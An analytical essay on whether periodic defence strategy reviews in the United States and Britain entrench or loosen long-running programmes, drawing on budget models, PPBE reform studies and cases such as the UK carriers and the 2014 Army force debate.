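# How periodic national strategy reviews affect the persistence of programmes and their funding

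## What a strategy review is and how it reaches the budget

A periodic review re-examines national strategy on a fixed schedule rather than in response to events. The best-known examples come from defence ministries, especially the Quadrennial Defense Review, which the United States Department of Defense completed five times between 1997 and 2014. Several years usually pass between reviews, during which wars start, budgets shrink and new technologies arrive. Yet many of the programmes that one review approved are still running when the next begins. A programme here means a funded activity with a purpose, a manager and a planned life of several years, such as an aircraft project, a laboratory or a computing centre. It is harder to establish whether the reviews help to keep such programmes running.

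The British government committed itself to buying two aircraft carriers in its Strategic Defence Review of 1998, according to *Carrier Strike* (2011), a report by the National Audit Office, the public spending auditor. When ministers took the main investment decision in 2007, the ships were expected to cost £3.65 billion. The same report put the estimate at £5.24 billion in July 2010, shortly before the next defence review, and at £6.24 billion in October, just after it. A new government was cutting defence spending, and its review reduced the number of carriers that would operate from two to one. Ministers also agreed to change the design to suit a different version of the planned aircraft. Construction of both ships continued, but the second would go into reserve without being fitted out, according to the BBC's *Aircraft carriers*.

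### Who orders a review, and why

Before the mid-1990s, the United States re-examined its defence strategy through event-triggered reviews, which start from a shock, a budget cut or a measured threshold. The Congressional Research Service's *National Security Strategy* lists two after the Cold War: the Base Force plan, which sought the smallest sufficient military for the new era, and the Bottom-Up Review of 1993. The idea of a regular schedule came from a commission on the roles of the armed forces, which in May 1995 recommended a full review of strategy and forces at the start of every new administration. *Quadrennial Defense Review* (1998), by Congress's audit office, GAO, records that the Secretary of Defense endorsed the idea that August.

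Congress then made the review a legal duty. In the findings of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 1997* (1996), reproduced by the Project on Defense Alternatives, legislators said that the pace of global change called for a new assessment. They also listed criticisms of the 1993 review's assumption of two nearly simultaneous regional wars, its recommended forces and the funding it proposed for them. They wanted a report by May 1997 and ordered an independent panel to assess the Pentagon's work and study alternative forces, which suggests that they did not expect the department to question itself without outside help. A later act made the duty permanent. Under the U.S. Code's *Quadrennial defense review* (2011), the Secretary had to examine strategy, forces, modernisation, infrastructure and the budget plan every four years.

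Drawing on interviews with more than 60 people, *Maximizing the Value of Quadrennial Strategic Planning* (Tama, 2016) concluded that Congress wanted regular reviews to prod the Pentagon into buying weapons for future threats ahead of systems that might soon be outdated. *The politics of strategy* (Tama, 2015), which covers several departments, gives a less flattering account in which policymakers started these reviews mainly to spur change inside agencies and influence the agencies' relations with Congress, and less to find new strategic ideas. Both sets of motives can be present at once, but a review that mainly serves the second set could satisfy its sponsors without moving any money.

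The model spread quickly. Congress imposed a Quadrennial Homeland Security Review in 2007. Hillary Clinton, as Secretary of State, launched a review of diplomacy and development in 2009, though no law required it, and President Obama ordered one for energy in 2014. Clinton had watched the defence version from the Senate Armed Services Committee, and her stated reasons were that it imposed discipline on hard choices and gave Congress a convincing framework, with priorities that matched the budget. The second reason concerns defending a budget at least as much as rethinking it. Opinion inside the Pentagon was less favourable. Tama quotes Jim Thomas, a former official who had worked on several of the reviews, as saying, "I can't think of a worse way of making good strategy".

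Lessons from defence reviews may not apply in other fields. *How an agency's responsibilities and political context shape government strategic planning* (Tama, 2018) compares three of these reviews and finds tentative evidence that their design and content depend on how much the agency relies on capital investment, how much political support it has and whether a law requires the review. The Pentagon buys weapons on a vast scale and has strong support in Congress, so a review with the same name may work quite differently at a small agency that spends mostly on staff.

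Congress renamed and revised the original review in 2014 and repealed the renamed version in December 2016, according to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code (2019). Mac Thornberry, who then chaired the House Armed Services Committee, saw the old review as a budget justification rather than a strategy document, according to the Air & Space Forces Association's *So Long, QDR*. The National Defense Strategy replaced it. The U.S. Code's *Secretary of Defense* requires the Secretary to issue one every four years, "and intermittently otherwise as may be appropriate", which leaves room for a review prompted by events. In each February without a new strategy, the Secretary must also tell Congress whether changed assumptions call for a revision.

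Strategy reviews do not always appear when the law requires them. US law requires the president to send Congress a National Security Strategy every year, yet the Congressional Research Service counted only one from the Obama administration by August 2013. *The 2026 National Defense Strategy by the Numbers*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the Biden administration took a year and a half to publish its defence strategy because Russia's invasion of Ukraine prompted a rewrite. The Trump administration released the latest defence strategy on 23 January 2026.

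### Five links from strategy to spending

A strategy leads to payments to suppliers only after four further steps: the multi-year plan, the annual budget request, the legislature's vote and the contract.

The strategy sets priorities, and a multi-year plan turns them into a schedule of intended spending that the legislature has not yet funded. In the United States, the two are closely linked by design. The U.S. Code requires each defence strategy to cover the major investments of the following five years, and the Pentagon maintains a rolling plan called the Future Years Defense Program. The Secretary of Defense must also issue planning guidance every year for the whole department's budget proposals. The President's annual request to Congress comes from these proposals.

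A strategy can have much less effect on a budget request if it comes out late in the request's preparation. When the January 2026 strategy appeared, the administration was already drawing up the budget for fiscal year 2027 and meant to submit it in early February. CSIS observed that the strategy would give structure to that budget, but officials must have settled much of the request before the strategy appeared, unless they worked from drafts. A new strategy probably has more effect on the following year's request.

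The legislature then votes on the defence authorisation act, which sets policy and authorises programmes, and on separate appropriations acts, which provide the money. The authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 became law on 18 December 2025, 78 days after the year had begun, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 NDAA*. Finally, the department signs contracts. After that, changing plans usually costs money, because the supplier has hired people and bought materials to fill the order.

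The British government published a Strategic Defence Review in 2025. The schedule of spending to carry it out, *The Defence Investment Plan*, followed on 30 June 2026, with £298 billion over four years. Hill (2026), in *In data*, points out that the plan came more than twelve months after the review and that the government had promised a ten-year plan. The plan contained about £15 billion of extra money, although the Ministry of Defence had asked for £28 billion, and military chiefs had to find £10.7 billion in cuts, according to LBC's *Starmer's defense investment plan revealed*. The Treasury had yet to decide where £4.7 billion of the extra money would come from. A reader of the 2025 review could therefore have known the government's priorities in some detail and still have had little idea which programmes would get money.

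A new idea has to pass through every step from the review to the budget, and Tama found that American departments needed separate efforts just to turn their quadrennial reviews into working guidance. An established programme already has a line in the plan, a sum in last year's budget request and signed contracts, so it continues unless somebody acts to end it.

### Persistence and lock-in

Persistence is the continuation of a programme or its funding from one period to the next, for good or bad reasons. Lock-in is the bad case, in which a programme that the government would not choose today on its merits persists because past decisions have made it costly or politically hard to stop. The test for lock-in is whether the government would choose the programme today, counting only the costs it can still avoid.

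This calculation excludes money already spent, because no decision can recover it. The avoidable cost is what the government still has to pay to finish the programme, minus what it would have to pay to stop. Continuing is justified if the remaining benefits are worth more than the avoidable cost and there is no better use for the money. A programme can pass this test even if it would not be worth its full cost. In that case, the mistake, if there was one, was in the original decision to start it.

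Britain's decision in 2010 to keep building its second aircraft carrier is a fair example of justified persistence. Ministers claimed that cancelling the ship would cost more than building it. Auditors estimated that cancelling it would save £200 million in the long term, according to a committee chair's statement published by the UK Parliament. On a programme costed in billions, that was a small price for a second ship. In *Liam Fox: Savings have been made in carrier programme*, the Defence Secretary replied that the auditors had also noted that building it made financial sense. He was defending his own decision, and a ship in reserve is worth less than one in service, but on these figures the choice was defensible. Keeping both carriers is harder to justify. Cancelling both would have saved £1.2 billion, and the military ranked them below other maritime capabilities, according to the same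 chair's statement.

The British equipment programme of the same period shows lock-in more clearly than any single ship does. Gray (2009), in *Review of Acquisition for the Secretary of State for Defence*, an independent report for the government, found that the ministry had ordered too many types of equipment at too high a specification, and that no likely budget could pay for them. Because the ministry "almost never cancels an equipment order", it slowed everything down to fit each year's cash. The average programme ran about five years late and cost some £300 million more than planned. Gray estimated that the delays alone cost between £900 million and £2.2 billion a year. Many of the items may have been sound individually, but nobody choosing afresh would have bought them all slowly at a higher price when ordering less would have avoided much of the extra cost.

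### Three rival claims

Reviews might themselves entrench programmes by giving them a new justification, which supporters can use in every later dispute about money. The defence budget expert Gordon Adams told Tama that staff can go round the building announcing that "The QDR says X, so we need to do X." The method of the first American review also suggests that reviews favour existing programmes. The groups that examined weapons purchases took the existing plan as their baseline and, as GAO reports, considered changes in funding of up to 10 percent.

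A second view is that programmes persist for other reasons and reviews merely fail to stop them. Gray traced Britain's overfull programme to constant incentives. The armed services compete for scarce funds, so they underestimate costs to get projects accepted, and they have little fear of losing a project once it is accepted. If that is the main cause, the schedule of reviews has little effect on whether programmes persist.

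Yet Gray also proposed more reviews, which leads to the third claim, that reviews loosen programmes that would otherwise last longer. He recommended that the law require a costed and audited review in the first session of each new Parliament, as a periodic "resetting" of the ministry's plans. The Ministry of Defence promised a review after the coming election and agreed to examine legislation. In the United States, Barry Pavel, who had worked on several of the quadrennial reviews, called them the best and perhaps the only chance for a defence secretary to leave a major mark on the programme. However, a commentary on Gray's report from the defence institute RUSI attributed part of the rising cost to serious underfunding of the 1998 review. A review that adopts more than the budget can fund creates commitments that the next review will have to undo.

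The most common observation, that a programme survived a review, is compatible with all three claims. The carriers survived the 2010 review, but they might have survived without it, and without it both might have gone into service. Telling the claims apart requires comparing outcomes with and without a review. For a programme that has funding today, let p₁ be the chance that it still has funding four years later if a scheduled review falls in between, and p₀ the chance if none does. If reviews entrench programmes, p₁ is higher than p₀. If they merely fail to stop programmes, the two are about equal, and if they loosen lock-in, p₁ is lower. Only the figures for programmes that fail the avoidable-cost test bear on lock-in, because a review that ended sound and unsound programmes alike would be no improvement.

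Nobody can test the effect of strategy reviews by experiment, and the obvious alternatives have known biases. American reviews follow presidential elections, so a burst of cancellations in a review year may be due to the new administration rather than the review. Officials may also delay a decision until the review is due, so the review appears to have caused the decision when it only changed the timing. Counting cancellations over a whole review cycle guards against this error. Programmes that a review praises may survive because they already had strong backers.

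Every American presidential term since 1997 has had a scheduled defence review, so few years can serve as a control. Better comparisons come from the years between reviews, from departments that hold none, and from Britain before 2010. No British statute then set a date for the next review, and the ministry that Gray examined was already cancelling almost no programmes. Programmes can therefore persist at that rate without scheduled reviews, though the British record does not show whether scheduled reviews would have made them more or less persistent.

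## How last year's plan becomes next year's starting point

If programmes can persist without scheduled reviews, the annual budget may be what keeps them going, because it is prepared every year whether or not anyone is rethinking strategy. The US Department of Defense prepares its budget through a cycle called planning, programming, budgeting and execution (PPBE), which dates from 1961. The Commission on PPBE Reform (2024), a bipartisan body created by Congress, conducted more than 400 interviews over two years to examine how well the cycle works.

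### From guidance to usable money

Planning turns a multi-year strategy into instructions for one budget. Pentagon policy officials base the Defense Planning Guidance on the president's National Security Strategy, the National Defense Strategy and a military strategy issued by the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The guidance sets priorities for the armed services and defence agencies in the coming cycle.

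In the programming phase, the services receive this guidance and a ceiling on their spending. Each takes at least a year to prepare a detailed proposal for the forces, staff and equipment it wants over the next five years. A central office of analysts, Cost Assessment and Program Evaluation, then examines the proposals and suggests alternatives, and the Deputy Secretary of Defense signs the changes. The result is the Future Years Defense Program, the Pentagon's multi-year plan.

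Budgeting concentrates on the first of the five years. The Pentagon's comptroller checks the prices and whether the services could spend the money in time, and the White House budget office adds its own changes, often very late. The request is due in Congress on the first Monday in February, about eight months before the fiscal year starts on 1 October. The execution phase begins fully once Congress has voted the money. The services sign contracts and pay bills, and their regular reviews of spending are meant to inform later budgets.

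A spending decision is well over a year old before anyone can act on it. Fiscal year 2027, for example, began on 1 October 2026. *Support for the Planning, Programming, Budgeting, and Execution (PPBE) Reform Commission* (Whitley, Bexfield and colleagues, 2023), a study by the Institute for Defense Analyses, puts the start of the central review of the military services' proposals for that year at about July 2025. The proposals were therefore about 15 months old when the fiscal year began. A service that needed a year to prepare its proposals must have started by July 2024, so its earliest choices were about 27 months old. *Defense Resourcing for the Future* (Sayer, 2024), a presentation by the commission's executive director, similarly says that the Pentagon needed to have an idea in 2023 or earlier to start work on it in fiscal year 2025.

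The Pentagon also has three years to commit procurement funds, so the last of the 2027 money could go into a contract in September 2029, more than four years after the services proposed the purchase. That gap is slightly longer than the normal interval between two defence strategies. The Pentagon can move faster through reprogramming, which lets it shift money Congress has already approved to a different purpose. According to Sayer, this takes about three months or longer, compared with more than two years for a full budget cycle.

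Because a new cycle starts every year, several are always under way at once, and a new president inherits most of them. Whitley and colleagues give the example of an administration taking office on 20 January 2025. By then the Pentagon was four months into spending the 2025 budget, the 2026 request was due in two weeks, and the services were partway through their proposals for 2027 to 2031. The first budget the new team could shape from the beginning was for 2028, which was also the last it would fully carry out in that term.

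The strategy itself can arrive even later. The Biden administration published its National Security Strategy in October 2022, when the Pentagon was finishing its review of the plan for 2024 to 2028. According to the same study, the first plan the strategy could fully affect was the one starting in fiscal year 2025. That year began less than four months before Biden left office.

### The rolling plan

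The Future Years Defense Program covers the coming budget year and the four years after it. Each year, officials drop the first year and add a new one at the end. When the plan for 2027 to 2031 replaces the plan for 2026 to 2030, four of its five years already have figures from the old plan. By the time 2030 becomes the budget year, planners will have included a figure for it in four earlier plans.

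The services are free to change those figures, but the Commission on PPBE Reform found that they typically draw up their proposals before the planning guidance is final. Without final guidance, last year's plan is the natural starting point.

The central review cannot make up for this because the plan is too large. It contains more than 4,000 active programme elements, the basic entries that group the money and people for one activity. An element for F-16 squadrons, for example, can include the staff, support equipment, maintenance and security. The review lasts two or three months, which officials told Whitley and colleagues is enough time for only a limited number of issues. Most elements must therefore pass through the review without anyone at the centre asking whether the Pentagon would start them today.

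A new programme faces a harder test than an established one. Planned spending cannot exceed the ceiling, so anyone who wants more money for one activity has to find an offset, which is an equal cut somewhere else. Suppose an established programme has $200 million in next year's plan, which already fits under the ceiling, and a rival idea needs $50 million. The rival's sponsor must show that the idea is worth $50 million and also that some other activity is worth less. The people who run that activity will argue against the cut, and if neither side wins, the old plan stays in place.

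Established programmes can still face review and cuts. Some officials complained to Whitley and colleagues that the Pentagon reopens settled decisions unnecessarily in each cycle. Others described services that planned more than they could afford and had to move money the following year. When one programme's costs overrun, managers may take the difference from several others. The plan seems to protect a programme's place in the budget better than the amount it receives, much as Gray found in Britain.

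Attempts to make the plan last longer have also failed. Defense Secretaries Caspar Weinberger and Donald Rumsfeld both tried to prepare a full plan only every second year, with a small number of changes in between. Under Rumsfeld, the changes became so numerous that the off-year work amounted to preparing a complete new plan. This showed strong pressure to adjust budgets every year, since far fewer proposals would have been needed if the plan had locked everything in.

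### A simple model of the annual budget

Davis, Dempster and Wildavsky (1966), in *A Theory of the Budgetary Process*, reduced annual budgeting to two rules of thumb. An agency asks for a fixed multiple of what it received last year, and Congress grants a fixed share of what the agency asks for:

requestₜ = b × appropriationₜ₋₁ + uₜ

appropriationₜ = a × requestₜ + vₜ

The error terms uₜ and vₜ stand for everything the rules leave out, such as a war, a scandal or a new strategy. If both are zero, each appropriation is a × b times the previous one.

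Suppose a programme starts with an appropriation of 100. Each year it asks for 5 percent more than it last received (b = 1.05), and Congress grants 97 percent of the request (a = 0.97). Congress trims every request, yet the programme grows by 1.85 percent a year, because 0.97 × 1.05 = 1.0185. The last column of the table shows what happens if Congress makes a one-time addition of 20 in year 2 because of a strategy review, and the review plays no direct part in later decisions.

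| Year | Request, no review | Appropriation, no review | Appropriation with a one-off 20 in year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 105.00 | 101.85 | 101.85 |
| 2 | 106.94 | 103.73 | 123.73 |
| 3 | 108.92 | 105.65 | 126.02 |
| 4 | 110.94 | 107.61 | 128.35 |
| 5 | 112.99 | 109.60 | 130.73 |

The extra money persists because the agency bases its next request on 123.73 instead of 103.73. By year 5 the gap has grown from 20 to just over 21, though proportionally it stays at about 19 percent indefinitely, whatever the values of a and b. A one-off cut of 20 is just as durable, and the programme would need about 12 years to get back to the 103.73 it would otherwise have received in year 2.

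A strategy review can therefore have a lasting effect even under incremental budgeting. If it changes a programme's funding once, every later sum changes too, and the new figure becomes the baseline for the next review. Reviews can entrench programmes in this way even if nobody ever quotes them again, and they can also make a cut last.

A review could instead change the rule, so that the agency asks for 10 percent more each year from year 3 onwards, with no one-off addition. Its appropriation would then reach 126.01 in year 5 and overtake the figure for the one-off increase in year 6. But officials would have to repeat the larger request every year and Congress would have to keep granting 97 percent of it, whereas the one-off increase needs support only once.

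The original study compared the model with the requests and appropriations of 56 non-defence agencies from 1947 to 1963. Simple linear rules of this kind described most agencies' totals accurately. The rules held for years at a time and then shifted. Many of the shifts came early in Eisenhower's presidency, which suggests that a new administration can reset them. The close fit is weaker evidence for the model than it seems, because any total that rises smoothly will be close to a fixed multiple of its previous value, whatever the reason for the rise. Steady growth in an agency's total also doesn't establish that its programmes are locked in, since they can replace one another while the total grows.

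The study left out defence, but the division of the defence budget has also been slow to respond to strategy. Whitley and colleagues split it into running costs (personnel, operations and maintenance) and modernisation (research and new equipment). The 2018 National Defense Strategy required the Pentagon to prepare for rivals of nearly equal strength, which favours new equipment. Modernisation had 36 percent of the budget just before the change and an average of 35 percent from 2019 to 2022. During Reagan's military build-up in the 1980s, it rose from 38 percent to an average of 45, but the total was growing fast then, so new equipment could be funded without cutting other budgets. It is hard to see a major change of strategy in the figures from after 2018, though they are too broad to show whether officials replaced old weapons projects with new ones within the 35 percent. Whitley and colleagues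 also stress that wars, labour costs and budget laws affect the split.

### Mostly tiny changes, with a few very large ones

Jones, Baumgartner and colleagues (2009), in *A General Empirical Law of Public Budgets*, found that most yearly budget changes in several Western democracies were tiny and a few were very large. If the model's errors were normally distributed, the changes would follow a bell curve, with far more moderate changes and almost no extreme ones. In most of the countries, increases departed from the bell curve more than cuts did.

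They traced the general shape to how people and organisations handle information. Officials cannot attend to everything, so they ignore most signs that conditions have changed. The mismatch grows until somebody forces a correction, which is then large. On this account, a programme that has received nearly the same sum for ten years may be sound, or nobody may have examined it properly.

Periodic reviews should help with this problem, because they are meant to make officials examine programmes before a crisis forces them to. If they work, budgets that are regularly reviewed should show more moderate changes and fewer extreme ones than budgets that are not. The distribution found by Jones, Baumgartner and colleagues cannot test this by itself, because it pools changes from many years and does not separate those that followed a strategy review. But it does provide a standard for judging reviews,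 since a review that only ever produces changes of one or two percent adds nothing to the ordinary budget process.

### Spending money in order to keep it

Managers can also defend a baseline by spending their whole budget. The Pentagon must commit most of its operating funds within the year for which Congress approves them, after which it cannot use them for new commitments. The Commission on PPBE Reform found that this can lead to a rush of year-end spending on lower-priority programmes.

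Liebman and Mahoney (2017), in *Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?*, measured the year-end spending rush across the federal government. Agencies spent 4.9 times as much on procurement in the last week of the fiscal year as in an average week during the rest of the year. Information technology projects that began at the end of the year received substantially lower quality ratings. The Department of Justice, which may keep some unspent money for later technology purchases, did not show the same fall in quality. This makes it more likely that the expiry date caused the lower quality, although one department is a small sample.

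It is less certain that managers were protecting next year's budget. They lose any money left unspent after 30 September, so even a manager with no fear of a smaller budget would be tempted to buy something. The study did not examine whether units that leave money unspent receive less afterwards, which would be a direct test. In the incremental model, the next request depends on the last appropriation, not on how much the agency spent, so leftover money can reduce the next budget only if a reviewer notices it and draws conclusions.

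Pentagon reviewers check for unspent money by comparing each programme's spending with set benchmarks, and they use the results when they prepare later budgets. A manager with money left in August therefore has good reason to worry. Congress also requires the department to commit 80 percent of its operating and maintenance funds by the end of July. That leaves 20 percent for the last two months of the fiscal year, slightly more than the roughly 17 percent that an even pace would leave. The rule should limit the year-end rush, but it also gives managers another reason to spend early.

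If programme managers often spend their full budgets for fear of losing money, spending records will make weak programmes look stronger than they are. Reviewers who take full spending as a sign of need will then confirm the old baseline.

### Is the process to blame?

Defense Secretary Robert McNamara introduced PPBE in 1961 to get away from incremental budgeting, in which each service asked what it could do next year. The five-year plan was supposed to make officials first decide where they wanted to be in five years and then work out the funding needed to get there. Even so, critics often call the system a rigid relic of the Cold War.

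Much of the system has changed since McNamara designed it. He set no spending ceilings for the individual services, so that his analysts could move money according to their findings. Melvin Laird, who became Defense Secretary in 1969, thought this put too much power at the centre. According to Whitley and colleagues, Laird gave each service a ceiling in 1970 and told it to draft its own plan. The rule that a new idea must displace something else within its own service's ceiling therefore dates from Laird's reform. Later officials added the formal execution phase in 2003 and repeatedly changed the timing of the reviews. The five-year plan and the programme elements are the main parts that date from McNamara.

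Rigidity is a more serious criticism of the process than age. Officials interviewed for the same study disagreed about what causes this rigidity. Some blamed long lead times and narrow budget lines, which slow the adoption of new technology. Others thought these were symptoms of weak planning. In their view, senior leaders avoid hard choices at the start of the cycle, so hundreds of smaller budget decisions take the place of a strategy. The Commission on PPBE Reform found support for both complaints. It criticised slow and inflexible funding, and described the planning guidance as often driven by consensus, often late and sometimes too vague to act on.

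The Pentagon has exempted several new bodies, including the Space Development Agency, from some of its usual layers of review. One official saw this as a clear sign that the normal process has serious problems. However, the evidence relies on interviews that focused mainly on what needed fixing, as Whitley and colleagues acknowledge, and many interviewees also praised the system.

Weak planning seems the stronger explanation for why programmes persist. Unless leaders say clearly what should stop, a faster cycle will carry the same list forward more quickly. Britain's defence ministry did not use the American cycle, yet it also ended up with an overfull programme and few cancellations. The problem can therefore arise without the narrow American rules, though they probably make it worse.

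### The reforms proposed in 2024

The Commission on PPBE Reform's final report, published in March 2024, made 28 recommendations. The most ambitious was to replace PPBE with a new Defense Resourcing System. Leaders would settle the main priorities by February of the year before the budget request, and the services would send in one combined submission instead of two. Under this schedule, guidance for fiscal year 2027 would have been ready in February 2025, still 20 months before the money became available. The main improvement would be that the services knew the priorities before they finished their proposals. But the commission expected them to begin well before the guidance appeared, much as they do today, so they would probably still use last year's plan as their first draft.

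Other proposals would make money easier to move after Congress appropriates it. The Pentagon could carry 5 percent of its operating funds into a second year, which would reduce the incentive to rush to spend money in September, before the fiscal year ends. It could also make larger transfers without asking Congress first. Sayer lists the proposed limits as $25 million for research, $40 million for procurement, $30 million for operations and maintenance, and $15 million for military personnel.

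The commission also wanted to organise the budget first by military capability, such as tactical aviation, rather than by type of spending. Sayer's example is TITAN, an Army intelligence system whose funding is spread over two types of appropriation and four budget lines. Under the proposed structure, its manager could move money from research to production as soon as the technology was ready.

Most of this flexibility would help programmes that already exist. A manager who can shift funds within TITAN can keep it up to date, which is useful if TITAN is worth having, but this does not help a rival with no budget line. The flexibility could even prolong a weak programme by removing delays that would have revealed its flaws. The recommendation most favourable to new programmes concerned continuing resolutions, the temporary laws that fund the government when Congress has not passed a budget.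 These laws generally forbid new projects, and the commission wanted to let the Pentagon start them in carefully defined circumstances.

The Pentagon began work before the final report came out, and by March 2024 it had plans to carry out 13 recommendations from the interim report. The larger changes, to the budget's structure and to how long operating funds remain available, need Congress's agreement. In March 2025, Congress moved towards the commission's position on new projects. The Full-Year Continuing Appropriations and Extensions Act extended temporary funding to the end of that fiscal year but, unusually, let the Pentagon start some new programmes. This exception covered one year, whereas the commission had asked for a standing rule. The commission had also asked for a dedicated team to work on its reforms for three to five years, so even on the commission's own schedule the work would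 not have been finished before 2027.

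## Why reviews tend to endorse existing programmes

The services can plan without a programme only if their leaders tell them early that it will stop. American defence secretaries have seldom used strategy reviews to do this, though a review seems a natural place for it. In *The History and Politics of Defense Reviews*, Cohen (2018) examined twelve reviews, from the Base Force plan that officials began in 1989 to the reviews of 2014. Eight came from inside the government and four from outside panels or commissions. Cohen wrote the study for the US Air Force at RAND, a research organisation, and drew on interviews with unnamed defence officials and congressional staff.

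He concluded that reviews more often record changes already under way than start new ones. He argued that this happens because a review has to satisfy several powerful groups at once, the same few people keep writing the reviews, and Congress rarely moves money for strategic reasons.

### Bargaining at two levels

Cohen borrows a model from the political scientist Robert Putnam, who studied how governments reach international economic agreements. A trade negotiator needs terms that foreign governments will accept and that politicians at home will ratify. Putnam called the range of options that meet both conditions the "win set".

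A defence secretary has to deal with arguments about money at two levels. The White House, Congress and the Pentagon argue about how much to spend on defence, while the armed services, the joint staff, the military commands and the secretary's own office argue about how to divide it. The review has to be acceptable at both levels, so its writers tend to drop any option that a powerful group would refuse to accept.

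Suppose an army has 500,000 soldiers. Its generals would reluctantly accept any figure down to 470,000, and the budget can pay for up to 520,000. The win set, the range that satisfies both limits, includes the present figure, so the easiest outcome is to leave the army at its present size. If the budget falls until it can pay for only 480,000, the win set shrinks to between 470,000 and 480,000, and the review has to recommend a cut of 20,000 to 30,000 soldiers. If the budget can pay for only 460,000, no figure satisfies both limits, and somebody must overrule the generals or find more money.

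The example helps reconcile two points in Cohen's account. He advises secretaries who want change to enlarge the win set, yet he also finds that budget cuts, which shrink it, are associated with more consequential reviews. A large win set leaves room for change but also lets everybody keep what they have, whereas a small one can rule out the existing plan. Persistence therefore depends less on the size of the win set than on whether it still includes last year's plan.

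How much a review can change also depends on the secretary's involvement. When the secretary takes little interest, each service can block what it dislikes, and the review can decide only matters in which nobody has a vital stake. A secretary who takes part can overrule some of these objections. Earlier choices also limit a review's options, which is one reason reviews in a president's second term tend to change less. The 2006 review, for example, built on ideas from the 2001 review by the same administration.

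### The Army's resistance in 2014

The 2014 review took place under the Budget Control Act of 2011, whose caps reduced defence spending by $487 billion over ten years. Strategic guidance from 2012 had also required the Pentagon to stop sizing its forces for long, large-scale stability operations, which weakened the case for a big army. Planners justify an army's size by choosing a war scenario and adding up the troops needed to win, secure dangerous sites and keep order afterwards, so the total falls if they leave out the last task.

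The Pentagon's central analysts suggested an active-duty Army of 420,000 soldiers or fewer. General Raymond Odierno, the Army's chief of staff, challenged their assumptions one by one, including how many troops would be needed to secure suspected sites for weapons of mass destruction and how many would be needed after the fighting. Some observers told Cohen that Pentagon leaders feared Odierno would take his case to Congress. Ashton Carter, the Deputy Secretary of Defense, decided that the likely gains were not worth the dispute. The final figure in the review was 440,000 to 450,000.

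Odierno had influence inside the Pentagon because, if unhappy, he could turn a dispute about dividing the budget into a public argument about whether the president was weakening the country. The other services had less reason to object. A strategy centred on Asia favoured ships and aircraft, and the review reaffirmed the Air Force's three main purchases, the F-35 fighter, the KC-46A tanker and a new bomber. The Marine Corps also faced cuts, but it offered its own plan for absorbing them, which gave it more control over how they were made.

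By resisting, the Army kept 20,000 to 30,000 more soldiers than the figure of 420,000 would have allowed. On Cohen's figures, the compromise was still at least 140,000 below the strength authorised at the height of the Iraq war. His account of the bargaining relies heavily on one interview with a former official, and others disputed how seriously the Pentagon had considered the deepest cuts. It is still plausible that a service fights hardest over the losses it considers vital, so that a review can trim many programmes more easily than it can end one.

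### The same authors, inside and outside

Cohen lists 13 people who had important roles in three or more reviews, and he says the list is incomplete. Michèle Flournoy worked on the 1993 and 1997 reviews, supported the 2001 review while at the National Defense University, and ran Pentagon policy during the exercises of 2010 and 2012. She then sat on the outside panel that examined the 2014 review. In December 2015 she told senators that the quadrennial review had become "a very routinized, bottom-up staff exercise". When their party loses power, many of these people move to think tanks and criticise their successors' strategies until their party returns to power.

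Outside panels draw on the same circle of people, which limits how new their advice can be. The panels of 2010 and 2014 both largely fell back on force sizes from the 1993 review. Chuck Hagel, the Defense Secretary in 2014, doubted that an internal review could judge the services' favourite programmes critically, so he asked that year's panel whether the Pentagon was buying the right equipment. The panel gave general directions for modernisation but no detailed list of programmes to expand or cut. It had a small staff and no fixed budget to work within, so it could recommend more of most things without choosing what to cut.

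It is hard to say how much the small circle of authors matters by itself. Any specialised field has experts who turn up repeatedly, and a review by beginners might be worse. Several of the same people worked on the 2012 guidance, which made clearer choices than most reviews and closely involved President Obama. This is partial evidence that bargaining and leadership matter more than who the authors are.

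The circle may still affect which ideas people propose. Nearly every review between 1993 and 2012 kept the 1993 review's standard of being able to fight two regional wars and added new tasks to it.

### Congress and the missing offset

Even clear recommendations from a review need funding from Congress. Cohen found that legislators move money when a programme overruns its budget, when it cannot spend what it has, or when a production line might close, but seldom because the strategy has changed. A former senior Republican staff member of the House Armed Services Committee told him that in the early 2010s many members saw the need for more submarines to counter China but could not find the funds, because the money would have had to come from something else. Inside the Pentagon, people proposing a new idea must also find something to cut to fund it.

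Congress also has fewer experts. In January 2017 Senator John McCain, who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, published his own detailed plan for the armed forces. He took the size of the Navy from an estimate by the Navy's chief and the size of the Marine Corps from the 2010 review. Congress can impose its own strategic priorities, as Republicans did in the 1990s when they pushed the Clinton administration towards missile defence. But individual members have stopped the services from retiring aircraft and ships.

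Congress was again reluctant to cut programmes in 2026. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), the Pentagon's request for fiscal year 2027 would reduce or end funding for several programmes, including the E-7A radar aircraft and the Black Hawk and Chinook helicopters. The House proposed to authorise $1.7 billion more for selected weapons than the Pentagon had requested.

### What happened to budgets and weapons

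In Cohen's figures, which run from fiscal year 1992 to 2020 and include projections, the departments of the Army, the Navy and the Air Force had roughly equal shares of defence spending for almost the whole period, whatever the current strategy said. If reviews had redirected spending, these shares should have changed. The 2001 review stressed long-range strikes, an Air Force task, and the documents of 2012 and 2014 turned towards Asia, where the Navy and Air Force would do most of the fighting, but the shares changed little after either shift. The only clear exception came in the mid-2000s, when the ground wars in Iraq and Afghanistan raised the Army's share. No review had planned that rise, and the share later fell back.

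The total size of the forces was just as hard to trace to strategy. The Base Force plan called for 26 fighter wings, or about 1,872 aircraft by Cohen's estimate, while the 2014 review planned for 971. The reviews in between gave the military more to do, including homeland defence and counterterrorism. Better aircraft and the end of the Soviet threat explain part of the fall, and tight budgets explain much of the rest.

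Budget shares, like agency totals, can stay steady while programmes replace one another, so the histories of particular weapons are more informative.

Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld wanted lighter forces that could deploy quickly, and he described the Army's Crusader artillery system as the "antithesis of agility and deployability". Crusader nevertheless survived the September 2001 review (Larson, Eaton and colleagues, 2018, *Defense Planning in a Time of Conflict*), and Rumsfeld did not cancel it until May 2002. The Army's Comanche helicopter survived the same review and lasted until 2004. The 2006 review emphasised ground forces and counterinsurgency, and officials debated whether to keep buying three types of fighter, but all three programmes continued.

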